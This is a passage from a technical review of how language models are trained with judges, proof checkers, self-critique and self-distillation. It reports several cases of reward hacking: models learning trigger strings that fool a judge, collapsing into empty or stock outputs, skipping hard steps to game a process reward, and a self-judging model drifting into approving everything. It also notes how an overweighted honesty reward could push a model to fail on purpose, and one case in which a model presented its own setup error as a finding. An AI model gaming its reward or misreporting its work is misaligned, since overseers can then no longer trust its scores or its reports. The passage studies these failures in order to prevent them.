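The over-critical judge passes an even cleaner set of answers, but it rejects half the sound work. This may be acceptable when collecting good solutions for a model to imitate, because more attempts can replace the rejected ones. In reinforcement learning, however, the rejected solutions also enter the update. The average advantage of sound successes exceeds that of lucky ones by 0.78 with the more balanced judge, but by only 0.59 with the over-critical one. Before division by the standard deviation, this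 gap equals the share of sound successes the judge passes minus the share of lucky ones it passes, which is 0.70 for the balanced judge and 0.45 for the over-critical one. An over-critical judge also delays the point at which FAPO starts to discourage flawed successes, because this happens only once the rollouts the judge passes outnumber the wrong ones.

Ding and colleagues trained one model with the untrained version of their small judge, which objected too often. That model improved less than the one trained with the better judge.

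These calculations assume that the judge's mistakes are random. If they were, having several judges vote would remove most of these mistakes, but judges tend to make the same ones. *Checking the Checkers* cites a study in which a panel of nine leading models was worth about two independent votes.

### Models that learn to fool the judge

A verifier's mistake does much more damage when the model can trigger it on purpose. *Checking the Checkers* reviews a controlled experiment in which researchers made a checker for arithmetic problems accept any response containing the word "python". The model trained with this checker had a true accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. When a similar fault worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it, because real answers brought more reward.

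Language models used as judges have faults like this even when nobody plants them, and larger judges are not reliably safer. Some judges approve a response that is only a colon or only an opening phrase. *Checking the Checkers* describes a training run in which 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. The "dhdhdhdh" in Karpathy's story is the same kind of failure.

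Step judges have a similar problem. Researchers trained a model against a process reward model and then rephrased its solutions. Rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of the gain had come from style.

Ding and colleagues produced a subtler case by accident. They tried a reward equal to the share of steps that came before the first detected error. A ten-step solution that first goes wrong at the sixth step scores 0.5. If the model writes only the five easy steps and then jumps to an answer, it can score 1, provided the judge doesn't mark the jump as an error. Their model learned to write the steps it was likely to get right and skip the others, which is a habit that a process reward should discourage. It improved at first and then stalled.

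One response is to retrain the judge on the tricks that fool it. *Checking the Checkers* reviews an experiment in which this cut the average number of wrongly accepted responses during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred on two datasets. Yet a new search found other strings that fooled the retrained judges between 9% and 31% of the time. This supports Karpathy's view that fixing one fault leaves others to find, but the fixes can still keep a training run from collapsing.

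A second reason to keep retraining the judge is that a fixed one has learned only from older solutions. As the model improves, its mistakes become harder to spot, and it produces valid methods that were not in the judge's training data. In one study outside reinforcement learning, the share of wrong solutions that a verifier correctly rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them got stronger. Mang and colleagues acknowledge that their fixed judge could come to undervalue new but valid reasoning.

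Keeping the answer check gives more dependable protection. Under FAPO, the judge can only lower the reward for a right answer, so a wrong answer such as "dhdhdhdh" earns −1 whatever the judge's verdict. If the model found a phrase that always made the judge approve its reasoning, every right answer would earn 1 and every wrong one −1, which is ordinary outcome reward. The developer would lose only the protection against luck. Mang and colleagues' rubric reward has no such safeguard, because the judge's mark is the whole reward. Gan and colleagues' method is vulnerable only in groups where every answer is wrong, where nonsense that the judge marked highly could still gain reward.

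Essays and research plans have no set answer to check, so training on them has to rely on the judge alone. Developers may have to compare its marks with those of a more trusted judge during training. In the "python" type of experiment, using a perfect checker at every tenth training step did not prevent collapse. Using one at every second step did, but the model still kept producing the trigger.

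### What a machine-checked proof guarantees

A formal proof checker is a verifier that rejects nonsense, however fluent. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a person or a model writes a statement and its proof in exact notation. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows logically from the stated assumptions and from results already proved. It rejects a proof that contains errors, even if two of them cancel each other.

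*VeriLogic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean as a source of reward for logic puzzles. Each puzzle gives some facts and rules and asks whether a claim is true, false or unknown. The model writes one argument that the claim is true, another that it is false and a third that the facts don't settle it, and then chooses an answer. Lean checks the formal proofs attached to the arguments for "true" and "false", but the argument for "unknown" has no proof to check.

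The reward has a part for the whole response, which depends on the final answer and the format, and a part for each argument. GRPO computes separate advantages for these, and the total for a token is

A(token) = A(response) + λ · A(argument containing the token)

where λ here sets the weight of the argument's own advantage. A valid proof can therefore become more likely even in a response that ends with the wrong answer, and a bad one less likely in a response that ends with the right answer. This is credit assignment within a rollout, which plain GRPO lacks.

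The separate rewards for arguments improved accuracy only slightly. Supplying the puzzles in formal notation was enough to raise Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on six sets of puzzles from 80.7% to 90.0%. Plain GRPO on the formal versions brought it to 92.7%, and the separate rewards brought it to 93.7%, a difference of roughly 16 questions in 1,700. Training with random rewards reached 91.9%, so most of the gain from reinforcement learning didn't depend on the content of the reward. It did matter which part of the response received each reward. Accuracy fell to 72.8% when Chen and colleagues swapped the rewards for the "true" and "false" arguments, and was 90.8% when they spread each argument's reward over the whole response.

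Letting the model repair its proofs after reading Lean's error messages brought the full system to 96.5%. All these figures measure how often the answer was right. Chen and colleagues did not report how often a right answer came with a bad argument, before or after training.

A proof that Lean accepts guarantees that the formal statement follows from the formal assumptions, but not that the statement means what the original problem meant. For instance, Lean's subtraction for natural numbers stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0, and a translator who forgets this can turn a false claim into a provable one. If a translation contains contradictory assumptions, Lean will accept a proof of any statement.

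Such mistakes are common. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five collections of formal problems that reported 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that no one could prove. Another system automatically translated answers into Lean and then proved them, and 84.5% of the answers it accepted were right. Chen and colleagues raised the share of translations that Lean accepted from 58.0% to 99.6% by letting the model repair them, but Lean can accept a translation that states the wrong problem.

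If a model could write its own formal statement, training would reward it for choosing an easy one. A developer who rewards proofs should therefore fix the statement before training, as Chen and colleagues did, and have someone compare it with the original.

The guarantee also covers only the proof. A model can write a muddled English explanation beside a valid proof, and Lean doesn't check the explanation. A failed proof doesn't show that the claim is false or that the reasoning behind it was bad, since the model may have been unable to write the argument in Lean. When a formal statement matches the original claim and has a proof, that proof is the strongest evidence of sound reasoning that any verifier offers. But most decisions people want help with, such as which tool to use or which treatment to try, have no formal statement to prove.

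## Training a model to criticise its own work

Karpathy complained that language models, unlike people, don't review a solution after finding it. The simplest remedy is to ask the model for a self-critique, a written assessment of its own attempt. A model can criticise any kind of work, including work that no program can check, and if it does this well, it needs no separate judge after training. How well it does this depends heavily on whether it has been trained to criticise its own work.

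### Rechecking without training

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again using the review. The revised answers were less accurate. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, one review cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

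A review is risky for a model that is usually right. Suppose a model is right with probability a, and a review spoils a right answer with probability b and repairs a wrong one with probability f. Accuracy after the review is

a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

which is an improvement only if f/b exceeds a/(1 − a). At GPT-4's starting accuracy of 95.5%, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 21 to 1. The model would have to be more than 21 times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one.

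Earlier work had reported large gains from self-correction. Huang and colleagues found that several of these gains came from experimenters using the answer key to stop the process as soon as the model was right, which prevented it from changing a correct answer to a wrong one. With this help, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA. But each question has only five options, so replacing self-correction with up to two random guesses among the remaining four whenever the first answer was wrong would have raised the score to about 88%.

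Gains from extra attempts can also look like self-correction. Three copies of GPT-3.5 criticised each other's answers for two rounds, producing nine responses in all, and scored 83.0% on GSM8K. A majority vote over nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

These results come from 2023 models that were following a prompt. Reinforcement learning later produced models that often stop to check themselves, but *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses in which most of this checking had little effect on the answer. Rewarding the criticism itself has had more effect.

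### How DeepSeekMath-V2 rewards honest self-assessment

DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek described in November 2025, writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. Its training has no final answers to check, so the reward depends on the quality of the reasoning.

Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier that reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a mark. For training data, they collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs, had a model write candidate proofs, and had mathematicians mark a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a proof with sound overall logic but minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or gap got 0. The verifier's reward was 1 − |v − s|, where v is its mark and s is the mathematician's.

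This reward has the same weakness as an answer check. A verifier that scores a bad proof 0 earns full reward even if every fault it lists is imaginary. Its verdict is then a lucky success, and training reinforces the invented criticism.

To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier on experts' marks of the verifier's criticisms. The meta-verifier reads a proof and a criticism of it, and assesses whether the reported faults exist and justify the verifier's mark. When the verifier's reward also depended on this assessment, the average quality score of its criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its marks stayed as accurate as before. The meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality scores, so part of the rise may come from criticisms that exploit its mistakes.

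The generator, which writes the proofs, came last. Because it tended to declare its own flawed proofs correct, Shao and colleagues required it to follow each proof with a self-assessment in the verifier's format, and rewarded both parts:

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |g − s|) · m

Here s is the verifier's mark for the proof, g is the mark the generator gives itself, and m is the meta-verification mark for the faults it reports. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. If the reported faults are accurate (m = 1), the main cases are:

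| Verifier's mark | Generator's own mark | For the proof | For the self-assessment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A bad proof receives a reward of 0.24 if the generator rates it as bad, and 0 if the generator rates it as perfect. A good proof that the generator rates as good receives the full reward of 1.

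The proof has to carry more weight than the self-assessment, or the generator could gain by failing on purpose. If a proof has probability p of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0, a generator that gives its own proof a 0 gets 0.24 + 0.52p on average, which is at least the 0.24 it would get for a deliberately worthless proof. With the weights reversed, the worthless proof would get 0.76, while a serious attempt with a 30% chance of success would average at most 0.60. Training would then teach the model to give up on hard problems, as an overweighted Brier score did.

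The reward trains the generator to report a best guess rather than a calibrated probability. The generator maximises its expected reward by giving itself 1 whenever p is above one half, so a proof it is 55% sure of gets the same score as one it is 99% sure of.

On very hard problems, the small reward for honesty can be the only training signal, and it can teach the model to recognise failure on problems it can't yet solve. Suppose all eight proofs in a GRPO group earn 0, and the generator correctly labels two of them as failed. A reward for the proofs alone would produce no update. With the honesty reward, those two responses earn 0.24 and the other six earn 0. Subtracting the group mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of +1.73 and −0.58.

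The generator's marks did become useful for picking out its better proofs. On 31 problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the generator made 32 separate attempts at each problem and revised each attempt up to seven times. The verifier rated the proofs that the generator marked highest significantly better than the average proof.

For the hardest competition problems, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 criticisms of each, then repeatedly revised the best proofs in response to the criticisms. It stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks or after 16 rounds. Mathematicians marked the results. The model fully solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad and four of the six from China's 2024 national olympiad. Both results are gold-medal standard. On the 2024 Putnam, a competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score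 was 90.

Those scores come from the whole system, including a very large search, so they don't show how much the self-assessment reward contributed. When the model failed to solve a problem fully, it typically identified the genuine faults in its own proof, which is better evidence of monitoring. However, this happened on only four of the 24 competition problems.

### Learning to solve by learning to check

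Chen and colleagues tried a more extreme design, rewarding the model only for judging its own solutions. The model attempts each problem eight times, and a program labels each attempt by whether its final answer is right. The researchers drop problems on which every attempt failed and balance the rest so that half the solutions are labelled right. The model then judges each solution and is rewarded when its verdict matches the label.

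They trained three small Qwen2.5 models this way on mathematics and compared them with the same models trained as usual to solve the problems. The last column gives their accuracy at judging solutions by another model.

| Model size | Trained on | Accuracy on six benchmarks | Tokens per solution | Accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | Solving | 20.2% | 1,604 | 46.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Checking | 21.7% | 1,227 | 62.3% |
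| 3 billion | Solving | 28.5% | 3,273 | 55.2% |
| 3 billion | Checking | 29.5% | 1,936 | 65.7% |
| 7 billion | Solving | 38.9% | 4,458 | 68.8% |
| 7 billion | Checking | 38.4% | 1,152 | 69.5% |

Training on checking alone produced about the same average accuracy as training on solving, with shorter solutions. Chen and colleagues also gave the models partial solutions with mistakes inserted by GPT-4.1. The models trained on checking recovered from these mistakes much more often than those trained on solving.

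The comparison overstates the benefits of training on checking in some respects. Training the smallest model on solving raised its majority-vote score on MATH-500 only from 52.2% to 54.2%, so there was little improvement to match. On the harder problems of AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 11.7% after training on checking and 18.1% after training on solving. The claim that solving doesn't teach checking is also weaker for larger models. Before any training, the 7-billion-parameter model judged 64.5% of solutions correctly, and training on solving alone raised this almost as much as training on checking did.

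Alternating between the two kinds of training worked best, with averages of 22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3% for the three sizes. Duo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeRLVR*, found a similar benefit with a 30-billion-parameter model. They trained it for 145 steps on judging solutions, some its own and some from another model, and then for 105 steps on solving problems. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was 79.8%, compared with 76.1% for 250 steps of solving alone, and its responses shrank from an average of 23,400 tokens to 14,800. Training on judging alone did not shorten them, at least on AIME 2024, where the model trained only on judging used 22,400 tokens and the model trained on both used 12,900.

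Neither method teaches a model to recognise lucky successes. The labels come from the answer key, so a lucky success counts as a correct solution, and a model that spots the bad step and rejects the solution loses reward. The verdict is also yes or no, so a model can guess it correctly half the time on a balanced set. Training therefore rewards many correct verdicts that are based on bad reasons, and neither method has a meta-verifier or anything equivalent to check those reasons.

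### Practising with a critic in the loop

*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) studies a loop in which one model writes a solution, a verifier accepts it or explains what is wrong, and the first model revises it. With an untrained verifier, accuracy soon stops improving. The verifier's scores keep rising over successive rounds because the revisions become more convincing without becoming more correct.

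The training method relies on mistakes being easier to find with a correct solution at hand. One copy of the model is given the reference solution and criticises an attempt, and the verifier learns to produce the same criticism without the reference. The verifier is also rewarded when its verdict agrees with the answer key.

On hard science questions, the trained verifier raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 11.5% to 42.4%, while an untrained one left it at 11.4%. To measure how much the explanations helped apart from the verdicts, Wu and Raghunathan supplied perfect verdicts on hard mathematics problems and varied only the feedback. Explanations from an untrained verifier raised accuracy by 5.2 points over a bare statement that the solution appeared to be incorrect, and explanations from the trained one added another 3.2 points.

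They then trained the writer inside the loop, with the verifier frozen and a reward that depended only on whether the last revision reached the right answer. The writer had already stopped improving under ordinary outcome reward. Its first attempts, made without any verifier, still got better:

| Problems | Before | After training in the loop | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (untrained model solves under 20% of attempts) | 36.7% | 47.7% | 30% |
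| Hardest (untrained model solves none of 32 attempts) | 10.7% | 14.7% | 37% |

Ordinary training for the same number of extra steps produced no gain. A plausible reason for the difference is that feedback turns some failures into successes, so more groups of attempts at hard problems give a training signal.

Most of this gain didn't require a trained verifier. In another run, the model criticised its own work without being trained to do so and without seeing a reference solution. The accuracy of its first attempts across both sets of problems combined rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% with feedback from the trained verifier. Training the verifier mattered more for revision. After 20 rounds, accuracy was 39.4% with self-criticism and 43.3% with the trained verifier.

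Wu and Raghunathan also addressed the objection that revision is only an inefficient way of making more attempts. With the same number of attempts, revising worked better than choosing among independent solutions, both for the untrained writer and for the one trained in the loop. Revising did not work better for the writer trained only on first answers, which had no training in using feedback.

All these figures count right answers. A reference solution can expose a bad step behind a right answer, but the reward for verdicts encourages the verifier to accept any solution with the right answer. It is therefore an open question how the trained verifier treats lucky successes.

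Essays and research reports have no answer key, and a better second draft doesn't prove that the criticism was good. Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, point out that a capable writer model may improve a draft while ignoring the feedback, which would make the critic's success lucky. When they replaced a small critic with a larger one, the critiques looked better but the revisions hardly improved. Using a larger writer improved the revisions a lot, even with the same critiques.

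Kim and colleagues rewarded a critic only when it identified a real weakness, the writer acted on the criticism, and that aspect of the draft improved. An 8-billion-parameter critic trained this way was more useful than a 120-billion-parameter critic without this training. When they alternated between training the critic and the writer, an 8-billion-parameter writer's score on WritingBench, a test of writing tasks, rose from 72.3 to 76.7. Language models assigned the rewards and scored the results.

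### When the model's approval is its reward

The generator in DeepSeekMath-V2 can't raise its reward by praising its own work, because training compares the mark it gives itself with the verifier's. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) trains a model without that comparison. It turns each prompt into a checklist of requirements, such as a length limit or a word to avoid. The reward is the share of requirements that a response meets, as judged by the same model that wrote the response.

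The model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. The model had drifted towards approving every item on every checklist, a failure that Dash and colleagues call "always-yes collapse".

They give two causes. The model's judgement is least reliable on the responses it most readily writes, because the same biases shape both. The writer and judge also share one set of parameters, so an update can raise the reward by making the judge more lenient. For example, a response that meets two of four requirements earns 0.5. The reward rises to 0.75 if the response meets a third requirement, or if the judge wrongly marks a third as met.

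Dash and colleagues combined several fixes:

- The model judges each item several times, which makes the reward less noisy.
- It also trains as a judge on examples with known labels, which come from outside the loop.
- Its own recent responses join those examples when its repeated votes on an item are clear enough to serve as a label.
- A penalty discourages "yes" votes on responses that fail at least one requirement.

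The score reached 74.8% with labelled examples, three votes per item and a strong penalty. Weakening the penalty raised it to 75.6%, adding the model's recent responses raised it to 76.3%, and using eight votes raised it to 77.0%. These runs lasted 100 steps, a quarter as long as the run that collapsed, so they don't show that the fixes prevent drift in longer training.

Separate judges did much better. After 500 steps with the same kind of checklist, a 20-billion-parameter judge brought the model to 84.2% and a 120-billion-parameter one to 85.0%. When the judge was a frozen copy of the starting model, the score stayed at 73.8% after 200 steps. Freezing the judge prevents it from becoming more lenient but doesn't give it knowledge that the writer lacks.

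### Shared blind spots

The main objection to self-critique is that the author and the critic are the same model. A misconception that leads a model to write a bad step can also lead it to approve the step. More checking doesn't solve this. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding any given flaw, except that the model never recognises one flaw in ten. After 64 checks, the model will almost certainly have found all the ordinary flaws, but it will still have missed the other tenth.

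Such flaws can also enter the training data. In its last two rounds of training, DeepSeekMath-V2 labelled new proofs without human help. The system generated many criticisms of each proof, and the meta-verifier reviewed the faults they reported. If it confirmed no faults, the proof got full marks. Shao and colleagues found that these labels agreed well with experts' judgements, but if every check misses a flaw, the flawed proof is used in training as an example of a perfect one.

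Checking can be easier than producing, because every step of a proof must be right and a critic has to find only one wrong step to reject it. Confirming a fault that someone has already reported is easier still, which is why Shao and colleagues could automate that part. Wu and Raghunathan's experiments with small critics offer some evidence that checking is easier. Their 8-billion-parameter writer reached 26.4% on hard mathematics with a trained verifier half its size, and 27.4% with one its own size.

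In *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, Li, Shan and colleagues (2026) measured where this advantage exists. They had a model answer each problem many times and used the share of attempts that gave the most common answer as a measure of its confidence. They then compared choosing the most common answer with having the model check the leading candidates and pick the best. At low confidence, checking was more accurate by up to about 5 percentage points. The advantage was close to zero at medium confidence and gone at high confidence.

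A critic can help choose among a model's answers when its attempts disagree, since the right answer may be among them. When nearly all the attempts agree, the most common answer is usually right, but choosing among the answers won't reveal a mistake they share. An invalid shortcut that gives the same answer every time produces this kind of agreement, so catching it requires a critic that examines the steps, as the DeepSeekMath-V2 verifier does.

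Li and colleagues built a training method around this pattern for problems without known answers. The verifier chooses which answer to reward only when the model's confidence is low. When confidence is high, the method treats the most common answer as correct and uses it to train the verifier. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.8 points over an earlier method that always rewarded the most common answer. But when the model is confidently wrong, the method trains the verifier to accept the wrong answer.

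Even the strongest models still need someone else to check their open-ended professional work. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published tests of six recent models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard the group expects of its employees.

A case from the previous month shows how a model can miss its own mistake. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment that GPT-6 Astra designed and ran on other models. Astra set the limit on response length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities, when its own setup had caused them.

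## Turning reflection on an attempt into training

A critique in the prompt can improve a model's next attempt, but the benefit is lost when the critique is removed, unless training changes the model's weights. Most methods that reward solutions or critiques give the whole text a single number. In 2026, several groups instead used self-distillation, which trains a model to respond without extra information as it would with that information in its prompt. In ordinary distillation, a student model learns to match the token probabilities of a stronger teacher. In self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, and only the teacher's prompt includes the extra information.

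### How SDPO assigns credit

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, call their method self-distillation policy optimization, or SDPO. A training step goes as follows.

1. The model attempts a task several times, as in GRPO.

2. Each failed attempt gets feedback. This can be text, such as an error message, or another attempt from the same group that succeeded.

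3. The model processes its attempt again, this time with the feedback in the prompt. This informed copy writes nothing new. It only computes how probable each token of the attempt is, given the feedback and the text before it.

4. Each token gets an advantage equal to the change in its log probability:

A(token) = log [ P(token | task, feedback, text so far) / P(token | task, text so far) ]

5. The update makes tokens more likely if the feedback favours them and less likely if it doesn't.

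In an example from Hübotter and colleagues, the task is to write a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to n. Qwen3-8B used `range(1, n + 1)`, which includes n, and the feedback was "Don't include n." With invented probabilities, the advantages might be:

| Token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| `return` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| `+` after `n` | 0.95 | 0.10 | −2.25 |
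| `)` after `n` | 0.04 | 0.88 | +3.09 |

SDPO puts nearly all of the penalty on the plus sign, whereas GRPO would penalize every token of the failed answer equally. Because SDPO compares the 100 most likely tokens at each position, it also raises the probability of the closing bracket, which the model could have written there instead.

The formula contains no reward, so SDPO can learn from error messages even when every attempt fails. Hübotter and colleagues tested this on nine very hard programming questions, training on one question at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs. Independent attempts by the untrained model found one in 41.5% of runs, and a long conversation with the same feedback found one in 35.6%.

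In ordinary training on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 contest programming problems, SDPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 41.2%. SDPO matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. SDPO still beat GRPO when the researchers averaged its advantages over each attempt, so some of the gain comes from the feedback itself and not from how credit is divided within an attempt.

The evidence is weaker where the only feedback was another successful attempt. Across two models and five science and tool-use tasks, SDPO averaged 70.2% and GRPO 66.6%. Most of that gap comes from one model on chemistry, where SDPO led by 80.0% to 56.7%. Without that result, SDPO's lead is about 1 point. GRPO did better in three of the ten comparisons. The method also depends on a model that can use feedback. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, SDPO did worse than GRPO.

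### What to show the informed copy

A complete correct solution may not be the best feedback, because it can differ from the model's attempt in wording, notation and approach even where the attempt is right. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) compared such a reference solution with a critique that follows the attempt step by step. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on 282 mathematics problems and tested it on 30, with 12 answers to each. QwQ-32B, a much larger model that had the reference solution, wrote the critiques.

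| Training | Right answers out of 360 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71 | 19.72% |
| Self-distillation from the reference solution | 110 | 30.56% |
| Self-distillation from the step-by-step critique | 129 | 35.83% |

The critique therefore beat GRPO by 16.11 points and the reference solution by 5.27. The 5.27-point gap is better evidence about alignment, because GRPO had no help from a stronger model. That gap amounts to 19 answers on 30 problems, and Kara and Ersoy chose each method's best checkpoint by its score on those same problems. The result is suggestive, but a different set of 30 problems could easily change the size of the gap.

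Their token-level plots suggest an explanation. On an attempt they considered fully correct, the critique produced positive advantages, but the reference solution produced negative ones almost throughout, because the informed copy gave higher probability to the reference's wording. On a wrong attempt, the critique made the advantages drop sharply after the faulty step, while the reference solution again lowered them for nearly every token.

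The critique works this way partly because language models tend to repeat text already in their prompt. Kara and Ersoy had the critic copy the correct steps word for word, then replace the faulty step and continue from there. Two other formats failed:

- When the critic copied the whole wrong attempt and added a correction afterwards, the copied error got positive credit.
- When it only declared the steps correct without copying them, the correct steps got negative credit.

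So a step's credit depends heavily on whether the critic copied it, and an invalid step will become more likely if the critic mistakes it for a correct one and copies it.

Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, tested directly whether the credit falls on errors. They took wrong solutions to logic puzzles and competition mathematics problems, used several stronger models to locate the errors, and measured how much the informed copy's probabilities shifted just after the first error. They then calculated how far this shift exceeded the shift in error-free passages of the same solution, in standard deviations. With a reference solution, the excess ranged from −0.17 to 0.21 across three models and three sets of tasks. With critiques by GPT-5.2, which had the same reference solution, it ranged from 0.63 to 1.20. With critiques that the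 models wrote themselves, also with the reference solution in the prompt, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54.

Maniparambil and colleagues argue that finding an error is a reasoning problem. A model has to compare its attempt with the solution line by line, which it can do while writing a critique but not while recomputing probabilities. Once a critique had identified the error, the credit often rewarded changing course. On logic puzzles, the informed copy preferred a word such as "Wait" or "But" as the next token at 23.9% of the positions examined after an error, compared with 7.7% after an error-free sentence. When the copy was given only the reference solution, both figures were 4.9%.

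Token credit that misses the errors can make training much less effective. In *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a judge write one helpful and one misleading explanation for each attempt, then scored each token by how much more likely it was given the helpful explanation than the misleading one. Averaged over an attempt, the score separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.505, which is about chance. They then trained gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, with this score added to the outcome reward in five different ways. Accuracy on AIME 2025 ended between 24.2% and 33.9%, compared with 64.2% for outcome reward alone. The explanations did contain useful information, since a judge that read them could pick the better of two solutions about 94% of the time.

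In the same study, SDPO worked well on biology questions when the informed copy received the correct answer. The token scores had an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, and accuracy on 50 held-out questions rose by 27 to 28 points. Measuring this AUROC is therefore a quick precaution before a long training run. However, because it compares right answers with wrong ones, it can't show whether the scores detect right answers reached by luck.

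A negative average score doesn't mean that the informed copy has detected a fault. Nguyen and colleagues found that a simpler score, which compares the informed copy with the uninformed model, was negative on average for both right attempts (−0.033) and wrong ones (−0.050). This is largely unavoidable because, when a model samples tokens from its own distribution, the expected log ratio of any other distribution's probabilities to its own can't be positive.

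### Three ways to get more from the feedback

SDPO rescores an old attempt, whereas *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) has the model write a second attempt after reading a critique, then trains it to produce that second attempt on the first try. The advantage of a second attempt is its reward minus the average reward of the first attempts. If a quarter of the first attempts were right, a right second attempt gets +0.75 and a wrong one gets −0.25. Every token in the attempt gets the same advantage, so the method uses feedback to find better solutions but doesn't assign credit to their individual parts.

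With critiques from a 235-billion-parameter model, this raised the first-attempt accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on logic puzzles to 80.2%, compared with 37.3% for GRPO. The gain on MATH-500 was much smaller, 54.8% against 52.6%. Using GRPO to reward both attempts left first-attempt accuracy on the puzzles at 35.2%, so practice at revising did not by itself improve first attempts. Song and colleagues also trained the model to predict the critique of its own attempt. This reached 88.0% on the puzzles, although the model was learning to describe faults rather than to correct them.

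When a model almost never succeeds at a task, the informed copy rarely has a good solution to work from, and an error message alone may not show why an attempt failed. *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RESD, a method that has the model write an explanation of each failure. RESD also keeps a playbook of lessons from earlier failures and gives both to the informed copy.

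In one task, the model had to write a program that accepts any tape containing the sequence BRBR. An early program rejected GBRBR because the tape began with G, and the reflection traced this to one state of the program. The next version skipped irrelevant symbols but could loop forever on an empty tape. After another reflection, the model solved the task. Across all tasks of this type, a 4-billion-parameter model solved 35.8% after RESD and about 1% after SDPO. Without the written reflections, the share of test cases passed fell from 77% to 51%.

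*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) describes the third variant, variational policy distillation (VPD), which also trains the informed copy. In SDPO, that copy gets no direct training in how to use feedback. VPD trains it to give higher probability to attempts that succeeded and lower probability to attempts that failed, given the feedback on each. The uninformed model then learns from the improved copy. With Qwen3-8B, VPD scored 49.6% on LiveCodeBench and SDPO scored 47.3%. On four science subjects, VPD averaged 77.2% and SDPO averaged 74.4%.

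### What these methods do with a right answer

All of these methods examine failures closely, but they do little to check successes:

| Method | Treatment of a right answer |
|---|---|
| SDPO | Uses it as the "correct solution" for failed attempts |
| Step-by-step critique | Has a critic check it, and can add a missing justification |
| Second attempt after a critique | Ends the exchange, so there is no second attempt to learn from |
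| RESD | Stores it as a solution, without a reflection |
| VPD | Treats it as a positive example when training the informed copy |

Maniparambil and colleagues likewise wrote critiques only for wrong attempts. Other methods never penalize steps in a right answer. In one, the answer check sets the direction of the update and the informed copy adjusts only its size, so a bad step in a right answer can be reinforced less than the other steps but can't be penalized. Cui, Li and Li (2026), in *A Brief Overview*, mention another that uses ordinary reinforcement learning for successes and self-distillation only for failures.

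SDPO could also teach the model the errors in a lucky success. In the invented table of 100 attempts, a "correct solution" picked at random would be a lucky one a third of the time. One example is the pupil who solved 10 − (x − 3) = 6 with two sign errors. Another attempt might expand the bracket correctly, writing 10 − x + 3 = 6, and then fail because of a later slip. If SDPO used the pupil's work as the correct solution, the informed copy would tend to give more probability to 10 − x − 3 = 6 and less to the correct plus sign.

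Bad steps within a successful attempt are also handled poorly. Hübotter and colleagues' template presents a successful attempt to the informed copy as the correct solution, which encourages copying both its good and bad steps. Zhang and colleagues say that SDPO skips successful attempts by default, which would leave their bad steps uncorrected.

Only Kara and Ersoy's critic looks for faults in right answers. Its instructions include a category for right answers with an unjustified or invalid step, but the critic has to label either kind of step "Correct, but missing justification", copy it and add what is missing. Adding justification can't make an invalid step valid, and copying the step makes the model more likely to repeat it.

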